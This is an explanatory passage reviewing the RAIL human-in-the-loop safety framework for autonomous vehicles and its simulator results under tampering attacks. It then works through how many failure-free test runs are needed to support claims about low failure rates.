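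Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, present a system called RAIL, which checks the policy but lets the person overrule everything. It can therefore compensate for a hazard the supervisor missed, but not for a bad takeover. RAIL calculates three risk values between 0 and 1, for a mismatch between planned and actual steering (r₁), a short time to collision (r₂) and unusual laser-scanner readings (r₃). It combines them as

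risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3r₁)(1 − 0.4r₂)(1 − 0.3r₃).

When the risk exceeds 0.3, RAIL mixes the policy's action with a protective one, such as braking. A maximum alarm from the steering or the scanner alone gives a risk of exactly 0.3, so neither can trigger the mixing unless another value raises the risk at least slightly.

Mixing two actions is not always safe. If the policy steers left around a bollard and the protective action steers right, an equal mixture of the two would send the vehicle straight into it. RAIL also learns which protective action to choose, and counts a choice as successful if no takeover follows within a set time. It would therefore count poor choices as successful if an inattentive supervisor failed to take over.

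Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL only in simulators and do not say who the human supervisor was. They compared it with HACO and with HAIM-DRL, a method that treats the person as a mentor:

| Test | RAIL | HAIM-DRL | HACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive: safety violations per test trip | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CARLA: safety violations in testing | 12.38 | 11.25 | 12.14 |
| MetaDrive with tampered steering or throttle: attacked trips ending in a collision or off the road | 34% | 65% | 75% |
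| MetaDrive with a fake obstacle in the scanner data: the same | 11% | 20% | 29% |

RAIL's advantage in ordinary MetaDrive driving is far smaller than the variation between training runs. The human expert in MetaDrive had 0.03 violations per trip. In CARLA, RAIL had the most violations of the three. RAIL did much better under attack. When the controls were tampered with, supervisors had to take over in 37% of its trips, compared with 74% for HAIM-DRL.

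With tampered controls, HAIM-DRL supposedly completed 62% of trips without a collision or road departure, yet 65% of attacked trips ended in one. These rates add up to more than 100%, so they must refer to different sets of trips. RAIL has no formal guarantee, and Wasif and colleagues list formal safety limits as future work.

### What clean test runs can show

Testing requires no assumptions about how people give feedback, but it takes a great many runs. If a machine fails in a share p of its runs, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so n runs without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n.

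| Clean runs | Failure rates they exclude |
|---|---|
| 20 | above 14% |
| 50 | above 6% |
| 100 | above 3% |
| 1,000 | above 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | above 0.0003% |

Yu and colleagues tested each parking method 20 times on a real car. The rule-based search had no near-collisions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. ParkingWorld had one, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 22%.

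Safety standards require far lower rates. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety functions, allows a function in continuous use at reliability level 2 fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one machine and four months for a fleet of 1,000. On US roads, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, so showing that a car is no worse would take about 300 million miles without a death.

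The runs also have to be independent and representative. Fifty trips along the same street on a dry afternoon provide much less evidence than fifty in varied conditions. Retraining produces a new policy, so strictly speaking the count of runs starts again, which is a problem for a machine that keeps learning from its supervisor. A fixed safety filter avoids part of this problem because engineers can analyse and test it separately, and the results stay valid when the policy changes.

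The same arithmetic applies to supervisors. To show that a supervisor misses fewer than one hazard in 1,000, testers would have to present about 3,000 hazards, and the supervisor would have to catch every one. Testers would also have to spread these hazards over ordinary shifts, since a supervisor who expects a hazard every minute will be unusually alert.
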